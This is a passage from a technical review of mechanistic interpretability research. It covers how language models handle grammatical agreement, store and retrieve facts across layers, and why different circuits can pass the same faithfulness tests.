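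The same head and neuron mattered for Spanish. To test whether they carried the same signal in both languages, Ferrando and Costa-jussà used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the head's outputs on English sentences varied most. This direction separated singular from plural subjects. Adding a multiple of it to the head's output on Spanish sentences with singular subjects made the model prefer a plural verb. Subtracting it did the reverse. The model's other top predictions mostly stayed the same.

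Unlike DAS, principal component analysis doesn't choose a direction for its effect on the answer. The researchers did tune how much of the direction to add, but the direction came from English and still controlled Spanish verbs, so a dormant route is an unlikely explanation. They found a similar head in the newer Gemma 2 2B, but there the English direction fully reversed the verb only for plural Spanish subjects. For singular subjects, it weakened the preference for the right verb.

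Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) compared 29 languages in six models in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*. They asked directly for a verb form, using prompts like "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: she", translated into each language. Within each model, they patched every attention head between prompts with different pronouns, measured the size of each effect, and calculated how closely the effect sizes across heads matched for each pair of languages.

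Models usually used similar attention heads for two languages whose verbs change with the subject. The heads were much less similar between such a language and one like Swedish, which uses "talar" for both "speak" and "speaks". The heads used for English were closer to those of the first group in the third person singular, the only case in which regular English verbs change in the present tense. Gidi and colleagues conclude that models share heads between languages when the languages require the same grammatical operation.

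Their comparison of languages with and without agreement has a weakness. If "she" and "I" take the same verb form, patching has almost nothing to restore, and the small effects that remain may be mostly noise. Noisy results would match poorly no matter which heads the model used. The similarity among languages with agreement doesn't have this problem, because the researchers also measured it with a score based on the contrast between two different verb forms. But a request to conjugate a verb is unusual text, and the heads involved may not be the ones that handle agreement in ordinary sentences.

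### Negation and missing objects

Agreement requires only one piece of information, the subject's number. Researchers can use other grammatical patterns to check whether models generally carry such information by a direct route. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) uses 29 grammatical tasks made of minimal pairs to compare methods for finding a direction that controls the model's answer.

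One task concerns negative polarity items, words such as "any" that normally need a negative context. "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed" can continue with "any", but the same sentence starting with "The" calls for "some". In Pythia-1b, information about the negation passes from "No" to "that" in the early layers, to "has" in the middle layers and to "landed" in the later ones. At training step 1,000, interventions worked only at the first and last words. "Has" became important by step 2,000 and "that" by step 3,000.

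Arora and colleagues found these positions with DAS, which had by far the largest effects of the seven methods they tested. They also adapted Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, training DAS to produce "dog" and "give" instead of the two grammatical answers, and it often succeeded. In Pythia-1b, DAS shifted the logit difference by 10.74 on average, compared with 3.66 for the direction of a linear probe, but the probe had higher selectivity, at 4.24 compared with 3.34. DAS even found effects in an untrained model. The evidence for the stages is still fairly good, because probes and DAS mostly agreed on which words mattered in which layers.

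A second group of tasks involves filler-gap dependencies. In "I know who the man liked", "who" is the filler. It stands for the object of "liked", so the place after the verb, called the gap, stays empty and the sentence can end there. "I know that the man liked" has no filler, so it needs an object such as "him". English uses fillers in questions, relative clauses and several other constructions, and many linguists think these share an underlying structure.

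In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) tested whether language models treat different filler-gap constructions alike. They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to learn a direction that makes a Pythia model expect a gap, training it on six constructions and testing it on a seventh. To rule out a direction that simply makes a full stop more likely, they also tested it on pairs of verbs like "ran" and "liked", which also differ in whether a full stop or "him" should come next. They used subject-verb agreement as a second control. In sentences with one clause, the direction had a larger effect on the seventh construction than on either control at every word position they tested.

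This is evidence of a mechanism that several constructions share, but the sharing was uneven:

- A direction learned from sentences about people ("who") worked less well for things ("what"), even within one construction. The usual grammatical account makes no such distinction.
- Rare constructions tended to benefit more from directions learned on other constructions, and common ones benefited less. Boguraev and colleagues suggest that a model sees common constructions often enough to develop separate mechanisms for them.
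- Directions learned from one clause transferred poorly to sentences with two. Their effect dropped at the first verb and recovered only towards the second, where the gap could occur.

The pattern for frequency rests on only seven constructions and has exceptions. Relative clauses were the most common of the seven, yet directions learned from them transferred poorly to the others. The researchers attribute this to how little relative clauses resemble the rarer constructions. That may be right, but it's hard to test with so few constructions.

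### Syntax or cues

In English, a verb agrees with the main noun of its subject, wherever that noun is. A model could get most sentences right with a simpler cue, such as "agree with the first noun". To tell which one a model uses, researchers need sentences in which the rule and the cue give different verb forms.

Nearly all the sentences that Yao and colleagues used, including those from WikiText, start with the subject, so agreeing with the first noun would give the right answer. They also tested sentences with a phrase before the subject, such as "At the office, the guards near the doctor", where the first noun, "office", is singular but the subject, "guards", is plural. The model still chose the right verb, and the circuit's sufficiency was 85%. So the model isn't simply agreeing with the first noun, but it could still be using a slightly better rule, such as "agree with the first noun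 that doesn't follow a preposition".

A sentence with two subjects would be a harder test. In "The guard that the doctors like is", the first verb has to agree with "doctors" and the second with "guard", so a mechanism that follows structure would have to carry number from a different noun to each verb. Yao and colleagues used only past-tense verbs in their relative clauses, and a form such as "liked" is the same for singular and plural subjects, so their results don't show whether L13 H7 would carry number from "doctors" to the first verb. Marks and colleagues tested agreement inside relative clauses, but their feature circuits didn't identify individual heads.

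Garden-path sentences test structure more directly because they mislead the reader about it. In "After the politician signed the bill", most people read "the bill" as the object of "signed". If the next word is "was", "the bill" is instead the subject of a new clause. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller looked for the SAE features that make a model expect a comma or "was" at this point.

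Many of the features they found in Pythia-70m concerned sentence structure. One responded to the ends of subordinate clauses, and another to nouns that are objects. Others had no clear link to syntax, including a feature for the word "the". Features for both readings were active together, so the model hadn't settled on one. When the researchers later asked the model questions about the sentences, it did not reuse these features to answer. A person who had worked out a sentence's structure would presumably use it both to read the sentence and to answer questions about it. However, the circuits reproduced the model's preferences poorly, as the earlier comparison of faithfulness scores showed, so they are missing other important features.

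Evidence from GPT-2 small suggests that the model relies on a large collection of cues. Africa (2025), in *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2*, started with 12 attention heads for sentences like "Alice walks" and added more for plural subjects, pronouns, negation, past tense and irregular verbs. The combined circuit had 125 of the model's 144 heads. But the starting circuit was found using only singular subjects, where always preferring "walks" is enough to succeed. Several of the added conditions, such as past tense, also require more than agreement. On plural subjects, the expanded circuit was right 53% of the time, compared with 88% for the full model, so the search probably missed much of the mechanism. Africa also warns against drawing conclusions from the circuits that performed poorly.

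*Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, takes an intermediate position, arguing that models reuse mechanisms for some kinds of grammar, but that these mechanisms depend on how often the model has seen a pattern and are understood only in part. In subject-verb agreement, some steps are more general than others. The number signal is quite abstract, since it works for new words, across several structures and, in Gemma, in two languages. The step that uses this signal to choose the verb form is less general, as the failure with adverbs shows. These circuits explain least about how the model picks out the subject, which is the step that matters most for the question of syntax.

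Mistakes alone can't settle the question, since attractors mislead people too. Boguraev and colleagues similarly point out, about their own uneven results, that nearly every theory of human syntax allows for exceptions and that linguists haven't agreed on how consistent a behaviour must be to count as following a rule.

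## Facts spread over many layers, 2024 to 2026

The agreement circuit in Pythia-1b consists of eighteen neurons and one attention head. Nobody has produced a comparable list for recalling a fact. In the three-stage account, early MLP blocks add facts to the vector at the subject's last token, but the account doesn't specify which layers a particular fact needs. Hochman and colleagues looked for those layers in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B and found that most facts need several layers, and that the models can usually reach the same answer through a different set of layers.

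### Finding the layers that a fact needs

Their search uses two operations on the vectors at the subject's tokens. For example, the model completes the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German".

The *lock* operation copies the subject's vectors from one layer into all the layers above it:

subject's vectors after layer ℓ + k = subject's vectors after layer ℓ, for every k > 0

Later tokens can still read from the subject, but the higher layers can't add anything to it. If the model still answers "German", layer ℓ is high enough. The researchers try every layer from the bottom up and keep the first one that works, which is layer 9 in their illustration with Merkel.

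The *isolate* operation tests a chosen set of layers up to that point. The first chosen layer receives Merkel's token embeddings, and each later one receives the output of the chosen layer before it. A model can often still work when layers are skipped this way because all its layers share the residual stream. At the skipped layers, the subject's vectors come from the prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English, so anything later tokens read from those layers is about the wrong person.

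The researchers build the set with a greedy search, which makes the longest jump it can at each step:

1. Jumping from the embeddings to layer 5 makes the model answer "English", so this jump is too long.
2. Jumping to layer 4 preserves "German", so layer 4 joins the set.
3. From layer 4, the longest jump that works is to layer 8, which joins the set too.

The search stops when locking the output of the last chosen layer is enough to produce the right answer. Hochman and colleagues call the result a minimal attribute path. "Minimal" means that the path should contain no unnecessary layer, but a shorter path may exist, because the longest first jump doesn't always lead to the fewest jumps.

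For each model, they ran the search on 2,000 facts that the model could recall. They then repeated it without the upper limit set by the lock operation, to look for alternative paths that end in higher layers. Path lengths in the table include the embedding.

| Model and path | Average last layer | Average length | Average skip, in layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama (32 layers), primary | 4.61 | 5.91 | 0.7 |
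| Llama, alternative | 13.93 | 9.47 | 6.46 |
| Qwen (36 layers), primary | 7.97 | 7.97 | 2.0 |
| Qwen, alternative | 18.06 | 10.47 | 10.4 |

The subject's vector is usually ready early, after several layers of processing. The paper's title also describes retrieval as non-contiguous, which fits Qwen better than Llama. In Qwen, 78.6% of primary paths skip at least one layer, compared with 33.1% in Llama. The other two thirds of Llama's primary paths use every layer until they end.

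A skipped layer may still contribute to the answer in a normal run, because the search only checks whether "German" stays the top answer. If three layers each raise its score and any two are enough to keep it on top, the search can skip one of them.

The vector at the end of the path is necessary for the right answer but often not sufficient. Replacing it and everything above it with Gates's vectors changed the answer for more than 99% of primary paths in both models. But when the researchers kept only this final vector and used Gates's vectors in all the earlier layers, the answer stayed correct in 55.5% of cases in Llama and 44% in Qwen. Later tokens therefore often must read from the subject before its vector is finished.

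### Backup paths

The second search found an alternative path for 80.1% of the facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. Hochman and colleagues also joined the beginning of a primary path to the end of an alternative one, and at least one of these hybrids worked for about a third of the facts in each model. Several different sequences of layers can therefore do much the same job.

The number of paths is a lower bound, because a greedy search with two end points can miss many paths. As with self-repair after ablation, it's unclear whether the model ever uses the deeper paths when nobody interferes with it. Hochman and colleagues suggest these paths could be leftovers from training.

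The layer where the alternative paths end depends partly on the test. In one check, the researchers gave the skipped layers vectors from the path itself instead of Gates's. The average path lengths hardly changed, but Llama's alternative paths ended around layer 18 instead of 14. The researchers suspect that conflicting information about Gates had caused the model to determine the answer earlier.

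### Why an edit can work away from the stored fact

Multi-step retrieval could explain why causal tracing is a poor guide to which layer to edit. If retrieving a fact takes steps in several layers, changing any necessary step can change the answer, even if the fact is stored elsewhere. For example, an edit at layer 4 could alter Merkel's vector so that layer 8 no longer produces "German" from it, even though layer 4 never stored her language.

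Hochman and colleagues propose this explanation but did not edit any facts to test it. A test would compare edits at layers on a fact's path with edits at layers the path skips. Redundancy also complicates the explanation, because an unedited backup path could still supply "German". A successful edit would have to outweigh or disrupt that path.

There is some evidence that an edit suppresses the old answer without erasing it. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) studied MEMIT, a successor to ROME that edits several layers, and used a method called MEMENTO to find text that restores the original answer when placed before the prompt. This prefix reduced what the edit added to the residual stream by 82% in GPT-2 XL, 87% in GPT-J and 64% in Llama 3. The original answer's probability then rose through the later layers much as it does in an unedited model. But MEMENTO also improves recall in unedited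 models, so part of the recovery may come from the prefix itself.

### Single neurons for famous names

One step in recall may be much more concentrated. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked in Qwen2.5-7B for neurons that respond to one person or place whatever the prompt asks about it. They compared prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The location of Donald Trump", and rescaled each neuron's activation so that zero was its average on unrelated prompts. They then ranked the neurons by

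stability = (average activation)² / standard deviation across the prompts

For 99% of 200 popular entities, the top neuron was in the first six of the model's 28 layers. Multiplying the activation of the top neuron for Barack Obama by −3 cut the normalised recall score for him from 1.0 to 0.12, while the score for Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 entities, 131 showed a selective effect of this kind.

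They also tried the reverse by replacing the name in a question with "X", giving X the average vector of many entities, and activating the neuron for the missing name. On 109 questions that the model could answer with the real name, the right answer was among the top five tokens 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they activated another entity's neuron.

These numbers probably overstate the neurons' normal role, because the first test reversed the activations and the second used a strength chosen separately for each entity. The evidence was also weaker in the other six models, including Llama 3.1 8B. The result is still compatible with multi-layer paths, since one neuron could identify Obama and later layers could use that signal to retrieve his wife's name.

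### How one matrix can hold many facts

Theorists have approached the question from the other end, by working out how weights could store facts at all. The standard model is an associative memory. Give each subject x a vector e_x and each answer y a vector u_y, all of length 1. To store a set of facts, add up one matrix per fact:

W = sum over facts of u_answer · e_subjectᵀ

Each term is an outer product, a column multiplied by a row. Multiplying W by a subject's vector gives

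W · e_x = sum over facts of (e_subject · e_x) × u_answer

Every stored answer comes back, weighted by how closely its subject matches x. Suppose W stores the capitals of France, Italy and Japan. France's vector overlaps with itself by 1, with Italy's by 0.2 and with Japan's by −0.1. Then

W · e_France = 1.0 × u_Paris + 0.2 × u_Rome − 0.1 × u_Tokyo

If the three answer vectors are perpendicular, the scores are 1.0, 0.2 and −0.1, and Paris wins. (In ROME's more general formula, W · C = V · Kᵀ, the weights reduce to this sum when C is the identity matrix.)

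Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, describes this as input features retrieving stored information. But he points out that the weights in any matrix multiplication can also be read as detecting combinations of inputs. The formula alone therefore can't show that a trained layer stores facts.

The overlaps limit how many facts the matrix can hold. As a rough estimate, two random vectors with 1,000 entries typically overlap by about 1/√1,000, or 0.03, so each unrelated fact adds about 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.001 to a wrong answer's score, with a random sign. Across 10,000 facts, these contributions partly cancel, leaving a total of about √10,000 × 0.001 = 0.1. The right answer scores about 1, so it nearly always scores highest, even though the matrix holds ten times as many facts as each vector has entries.

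In general, the interference from N facts is about √N / d for vectors with d entries, so it stays small as long as N is well below d², the number of weights in the matrix. With perpendicular vectors, the limit would be only d facts. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, proved that capacity grows in proportion to the number of weights, apart from logarithmic factors. They proved a similar result for MLP blocks and showed that no method can do much better.

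They then built a one-layer transformer that has to find a subject and a relation among irrelevant tokens and return the right answer. It can store all the facts if it has either enough attention weights or enough MLP weights, so the task itself doesn't require storing them in the MLP. In trained models, adding attention weights could make up for fewer MLP weights, as long as attention was large enough to pick out the relevant tokens.

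In a simplified version, Nichani and colleagues also tracked the order in which the model learns. When there are many more subjects than relations, the model first learns which answers fit a relation, and only later which answer belongs to which subject. In the first stage, it would answer a question about the capital of France with the capital of a random country. The relation heads in Pythia similarly promote answers that fit the relation, regardless of the subject.

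A capacity proof shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (Vural, Bietti and colleagues, 2026) analyses the first few steps of training on a related task. A one-layer model can reach nearly the best possible capacity on short sequences with about as little data as the task allows. It needs more weights or more examples when sequences are long, because the relevant token is harder to find.

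### Storing the facts in the embeddings

Nichani and colleagues kept the subjects' vectors random and fixed, so the model had to store the facts in its other weights. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026), Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues let the model learn those vectors too. They proved that an MLP with R log N neurons, up to a constant factor, is then enough to recall facts covering R relations and N subjects.

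In their construction, each possible answer has a code made of +1s and −1s, and a subject's embedding is a list of the codes for all its answers. Here is a small invented case. Ana was born in Lima and works in Quito. Lima's code is (+1, −1) and Quito's is (−1, −1), so Ana's embedding is

(+1, −1 | −1, −1 | 0)

The last entry is reserved for the relation. "Works in" is relation 2, so its embedding is zero everywhere except for a 2 at the end. Attention adds the two embeddings, and the MLP receives

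(+1, −1 | −1, −1 | 2)

For block number ℓ and relation number j, the MLP computes a penalty of 2 × |j − ℓ| and applies this to every entry v of the block:

output = ReLU(v − penalty) − ReLU(−v − penalty)

Block 2 has a penalty of 0, so its entries pass through unchanged. Block 1 has a penalty of 2, which is larger than any entry, so both terms are zero. Adding the blocks gives (−1, −1), the code for Quito.

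The weights of this MLP contain no information about Ana. If she worked in Lima, only her embedding would change. The growth rates lead to the same conclusion. For 16 relations and 4,096 subjects, R log N is 16 × 12 = 192, using logarithms to base 2. Doubling the number of subjects doubles the number of facts from 65,536 to 131,072, but raises R log N only to 208, and an MLP that grows by 8% can't store all the additional facts. They are in the embedding table, which gains 4,096 rows. Ravfogel and colleagues note that the total number of parameters is similar to that of an associative memory, so the construction moves the facts to the embedding table but still needs a similar amount of storage.

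Training produced solutions of this type. With 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, a one-layer model with learned embeddings memorised every fact once the embeddings had 128 entries. With fixed random embeddings, it needed 512. The researchers then froze the trained MLP, generated a new set of random facts, and calculated subject embeddings to encode them. The model answered many questions about the new facts without further training. The same procedure gave close to chance accuracy on a model trained with fixed embeddings.

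The two kinds of storage also lead to different mistakes when a model is too small. In a model with learned embeddings, 84% of the errors were true facts about the right subject but for the wrong relation, such as Ana's birthplace instead of her workplace. In a model with fixed embeddings and about the same accuracy, the share was 39%.

### Swapping the MLP instead

Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, ran the opposite test. They built or trained an MLP to store a set of facts, froze it inside a one-layer transformer, and trained the rest of the model to answer questions about those facts. They then replaced the MLP with one that held different facts. The model's answers should change to match the new facts if it was looking them up in the MLP, but stay the same if attention had memorised the original answers.

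The answers followed the new MLP more than 99% of the time. The researchers repeated the test on artificial sentences about authors and their books. The model again gave the new facts with over 99% accuracy, and its loss on the other words rose by only about 3%. When they changed 10% of the facts, replacing the whole MLP scored about twice as well as ROME, MEMIT and another editing method.

Dugan and colleagues had to change the transformer to get this clean separation. They removed the residual connections, tied the MLP's embeddings to the transformer's, froze the normalisation before the MLP, and fixed attention's value and output matrices to pass vectors through unchanged. An ordinary language model has residual connections and trains all its parts together. The swap therefore shows that a transformer can use an MLP as a replaceable store of facts, but not that normal training produces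 one.

They also found that an MLP that stores more facts can be harder for the rest of the model to use. Such MLPs tended to react more sharply to small changes in their input, which may make the surrounding weights difficult to train.

In *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer model on prompts that contained two subjects with their answers and then a third subject. The model had to infer the relation before it could look up the missing answer. The MLP already stored the facts and stayed frozen, and the rest of the model often learned to use it from as few as eight training sequences. The model developed similar attention patterns whether the MLP had been constructed to store the facts or had learned them through training.

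### What the toy models imply for pretrained ones

In these experiments, the facts were stored wherever the design allowed. The answers changed accordingly when Ravfogel and colleagues changed the embeddings and when Dugan and colleagues changed the MLP. A pretrained model could use both kinds of storage, in many layers at once.

The embedding account can't apply directly to most names. "Angela Merkel" is several tokens, so the embedding table has no row specific to her. The weights of early layers must supply some of the information that turns "Angela" and "Merkel" into a vector containing "German". An associative memory could describe that step, and the geometric account could describe how one fact is later selected from the finished vector. This combination would resemble enrichment followed by extraction.

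Ravfogel and colleagues looked for such vectors in five pretrained models. They trained linear probes to predict the output vector of the right answer from the vector at the subject. On facts from Wikipedia that the models knew, the best probes ranked the right token first 53% to 55% of the time, compared with 14% to 18% for always guessing the most common answer. The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is only correlational.

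The depth at which probes work best is also hard to reconcile with the minimal paths. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probes worked best about three quarters of the way through the network, but Hochman and colleagues found that the subject's vector was usually ready by about layer 5. Attention heads can translate a fact as they copy it, so the model can use the fact before it is in a form that the probe can read easily.

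Exchanging weights between two language models would test the theories more directly. Researchers could continue training two copies of a partly trained model on texts that differ only in their facts about a few thousand invented people. They could then move the embeddings, the attention weights or the MLP blocks of chosen layers from one copy to the other, and record which version of the facts the model gives. If moving a group of layers changed the answer but moving any one of them did not, the fact would be spread across the group. Comparing these layers with the minimal paths for the same facts would show whether the layers that a fact passes through are also the ones that store it.

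The two copies might diverge so much during training that any exchange between them damages the model. To measure this, the researchers would need a third copy trained on the same facts as the first in a different order.

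## Different circuits that pass the same tests, 2025 to 2026

The completeness test that Wang and colleagues used on the IOI circuit accounted for the possibility that a model has two identical circuits for one task. Later researchers asked how many different explanations can pass the same tests. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data allow only one set of values for its parameters. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) applied the term to interpretability, where an explanation of a behaviour is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the field's criteria.

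### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

They trained networks small enough that they could list every circuit. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output. It computes exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of the inputs is true. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler steps, such as

(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

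First they ran each possible circuit alone, with all other neurons and connections removed, and 85 circuits gave the right answer every time. They then looked for ways to label the neurons in these circuits as logic gates and found 45,543 consistent labellings, an average of 536 per circuit. They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for groups of neurons that passed every interchange intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

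As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations (labelled circuits) per network rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one explanation. Training a network on several logic gates together reduced the number.

XOR has only four possible inputs, so there are few chances to rule out a wrong explanation. A language task has thousands of prompts that could rule one out, but a language model also has far more possible circuits. Méloux and colleagues couldn't list the circuits of a large network, but they found 3,209 valid ones in the last few layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

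### Matching any algorithm to any network

DAS uses a rotation to match an algorithm's variables to a network's activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the rotation becomes an arbitrary invertible function φ, which they call an alignment map:

z = φ(h)

new h = φ⁻¹(z_base, with its first k entries taken from z_source)

They proved that a perfect match then exists between a network and any algorithm that gives the same answers. The proof assumes that different inputs produce different activations in every layer, that every layer has activations leading to each possible answer, and that the network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

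In IOI, for example, suppose the algorithm uses one variable to record whether the giver is named first or second, and then outputs the other name.

1. Each prompt has its own activation, so φ can work like a lookup table. It finds the prompt, writes "first" or "second" in one entry of z, and stores the prompt's identity in the remaining entries.
2. The intervention puts "first" into the entry for a prompt whose giver was second. No real prompt produces this combination, so the person designing φ can choose which activation φ⁻¹ returns for it.
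3. They choose an activation that makes the network output the name the algorithm requires.

The map carried out the algorithm, and the network only had to be able to produce each name. Passing the test therefore provides no evidence about the steps the network takes.

Sutter and colleagues used small invertible neural networks as alignment maps for Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The maps reached 100% interchange accuracy on IOI even when the models had random weights and couldn't do the task.

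A rotation can't act as a lookup table, so the proof fails if φ is restricted to linear maps. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only after the model had learned the task during training. But the restriction assumes that models store information linearly, and there is evidence that they don't always. Researchers who use more flexible maps have no agreed way to decide how much flexibility to allow, which is the problem Hewitt and Liang tried to solve for probes.

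Testing on new inputs offers some protection against misleading results. When Sutter and colleagues trained a nonlinear map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. The map had apparently memorised the training names instead of finding a variable that the model uses for any name.

### Circuits that barely overlap

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 small. They used gradient descent to choose among about 32,500 connections. After finding one circuit, they searched for another, with a penalty for reusing connections. To test each circuit, they set every connection outside it to zero and counted how often the right answer still scored higher than the wrong one. The overlap in the table is the number of connections shared by both circuits, divided by the number that appear in either.

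| Task | First circuit | Second circuit | Overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IOI | 100% | 100% | 4.1% |
| Gender of "himself" or "herself" | 96.0% | 95.3% | 6.2% |
| Number of "himself" or "themselves" | 98.0% | 91.3% | 5.3% |
| "This" or "these" with a noun | 100% | 96.2% | 5.8% |
| Python documentation | 98.9% | 100% | 11.0% |

The two IOI circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 connections and share 96. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 46.

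These circuits are not backups for each other, though. When Chen and colleagues removed the first one from the model, accuracy fell to 46%, about the same as guessing between the two names, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections were still in place. Either the 96 shared connections are essential, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is inactive.

Chen and colleagues argue against a common core, but some of their results suggest one. The IOI circuits from twenty searches had 11 connections in common, while twenty random sets, each with about 3% of the connections, would almost certainly have none. Those 11 connections were over 90% accurate on their own, and three of them reached 86.7%. Chen and colleagues reply that no single connection is essential. Removing any one of the three from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, although removing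 any two cut it to about 31%. They also found working circuits without the three connections, but only after splitting IOI by the order of the names.

The three connections form a path from the input through the first MLP block to the values of head 10.7, and then to the output. Head 10.7 is the copy suppression head, which lowers the score of "Mary" in the full model. In the three-connection circuit, its queries and keys receive no input, so it has to spread its attention about evenly over the prompt. If it still lowers the score of each word it attends to, the score of "John" falls more than that of "Mary" because "John" occurs twice. That would give the right answer by a method the full model doesn't normally use. Accuracy measures only which name scores higher, so it can't distinguish the two methods.

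### Why searches disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from the search methods. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, examined why EAP-IG finds different circuits when it runs on a new sample of similar prompts. EAP-IG averages the slope over evenly spaced blends of two prompts, but an activation may do most of its changing in one part of that range. Their method, CEAP, multiplies each slope by how far the activation moves in that step:

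EAP-IG: (total change in activation) × (average slope)

CEAP: sum over steps of (change in activation during the step) × (slope at its start)

Suppose an activation goes from 0 to 2 to 3 and then stays at 3 for two more steps. Each unit up to 2 adds 2 to the output, and anything above 2 adds nothing, so the true effect is 4. The slopes at the start of the four steps are 2, 0, 0 and 0. EAP-IG multiplies the total change by the average slope, which gives 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. CEAP multiplies each step's change by its own slope and adds the results. Only the first step contributes, which gives 2 × 2 = 4. In tests on GPT-2 and Pythia models, circuits found from different samples overlapped with each other at least as much under CEAP as under EAP-IG, and often more.

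Circuits still depend on a sentence's wording, even with a better estimate. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 agreement sentences in GPT-2 small. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Models trained to have sparse weights did not clearly do better.

The third source of variation is the faithfulness score, which can vary greatly between prompts. The score divides the circuit's effect by the full model's effect. If the circuit falls short by 0.05, the error is 10% when the model's effect is 0.5 but 500% when it is 0.01. Wu and colleagues therefore consider most of the extreme scores harmless. Division by small model effects could explain some of the outliers that Miller and colleagues found for the IOI circuit.

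### Testing a circuit on other versions of the task

Two circuits with different connections may still perform the same computation. Researchers can check this by testing each circuit on the inputs used to find the other.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether circuits found on one variant of a task also worked on another, using four tasks. For IOI, they changed the number of people, the sentence structure or the type of name. They counted a circuit as failing if it did worse on the other variant than the circuit found on that variant, by more than random variation would explain.

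| Task | Both directions work | One direction works | Neither works |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IOI, three models | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| All four tasks | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In one task, the prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks about one box. A circuit that Qwen2.5-7B used for the first object on the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 for that object, but its faithfulness fell to 0.27 for the eighth.

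The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence for separate mechanisms, but they aren't conclusive, because each circuit kept only the top 5% of connections. A circuit could fail on a new variant because it lacks one connection that the variant requires, even if the rest of the computation is the same.

A circuit can also score well on mixed data while combining separate mechanisms. Rai and colleagues mixed arithmetic prompts with prompts about boxes and ran one search on Llama 3.1 8B. The resulting circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes. Circuits found for one task alone scored 0.12 or lower on the other. Nearly all of the combined circuit's connections came from one or both of the separate circuits, so the search had merged two mechanisms into one circuit. Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts by their attribution scores before searching.

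Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found the opposite case, where the circuits differed but the computation apparently didn't. They studied the task of continuing a repeated sequence of unrelated words, which induction heads perform. They varied only how common the words were in the training data and used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models.

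Circuits for common and rare words differed, but so did circuits from repeated searches on equally common words. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits overlapped by an average of 38.5% within a frequency group and 36.6% between groups. Connections that appeared in only one group's circuits gave 81% to 97% as much benefit on other groups' words as on their own group's words. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most groups were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

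A smaller study of subject-verb agreement, with common and rare subjects and an attractor before the verb, gave the same pattern in all five models. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. The tests distinguished the two mechanisms.

These results are compatible with the failures that Rai and colleagues found. Replacing a common word with a rare one doesn't change the structure of the task, while adding a third person may require extra steps.

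The test also has to keep only the connections that are in the circuit. Suppose a head sends its output to three later components, but the circuit includes only one of those connections. *Edge-level* evaluation keeps that one and corrupts the other two. *Source-level* evaluation keeps all three, because the head is in the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that source-level evaluation could raise a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. When unselected connections can add that much accuracy, it is hard to tell which circuit explains the behaviour better.

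### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

If many circuits are available, researchers need a score that picks out the better ones. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether faithfulness does this. Ten of their fourteen tasks came from InterpBench, a benchmark of small transformers built to perform a task with a circuit their developers specified. The other four had published circuits: IOI, Greater-Than, acronyms and Python documentation.

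They ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and a method that learns a mask over the connections. Each ran 30 times per task, for 1,680 outputs, and every output had the same size as the known or published circuit for its task. They then compared pairs of different circuits that one method had found for one task, using two measurements:

- **Faithfulness:** how closely the circuit's output probabilities match the model's on 100 prompts, measured by KL divergence.
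- **Held-out behaviour:** how often the circuit gives the same answer as the model on 100 other prompts, with activations from random prompts outside the circuit. (For Greater-Than, they counted valid answers instead.)

A pair of circuits is misranked when the one that scores better on faithfulness has worse held-out behaviour. The table gives the percentage of misranked pairs for each type of value that replaced the activations outside the circuit.

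| Search method | Published circuits, random prompt | Published circuits, zero | InterpBench, random prompt | InterpBench, zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EAP | 15.9 | 44.1 | 7.2 | 29.5 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4 | 37.6 | 2.5 | 5.7 |
| ACDC | 20.6 | 39.9 | 8.4 | 51.9 |
| Learned mask | 13.2 | 42.9 | 16.2 | 38.9 |

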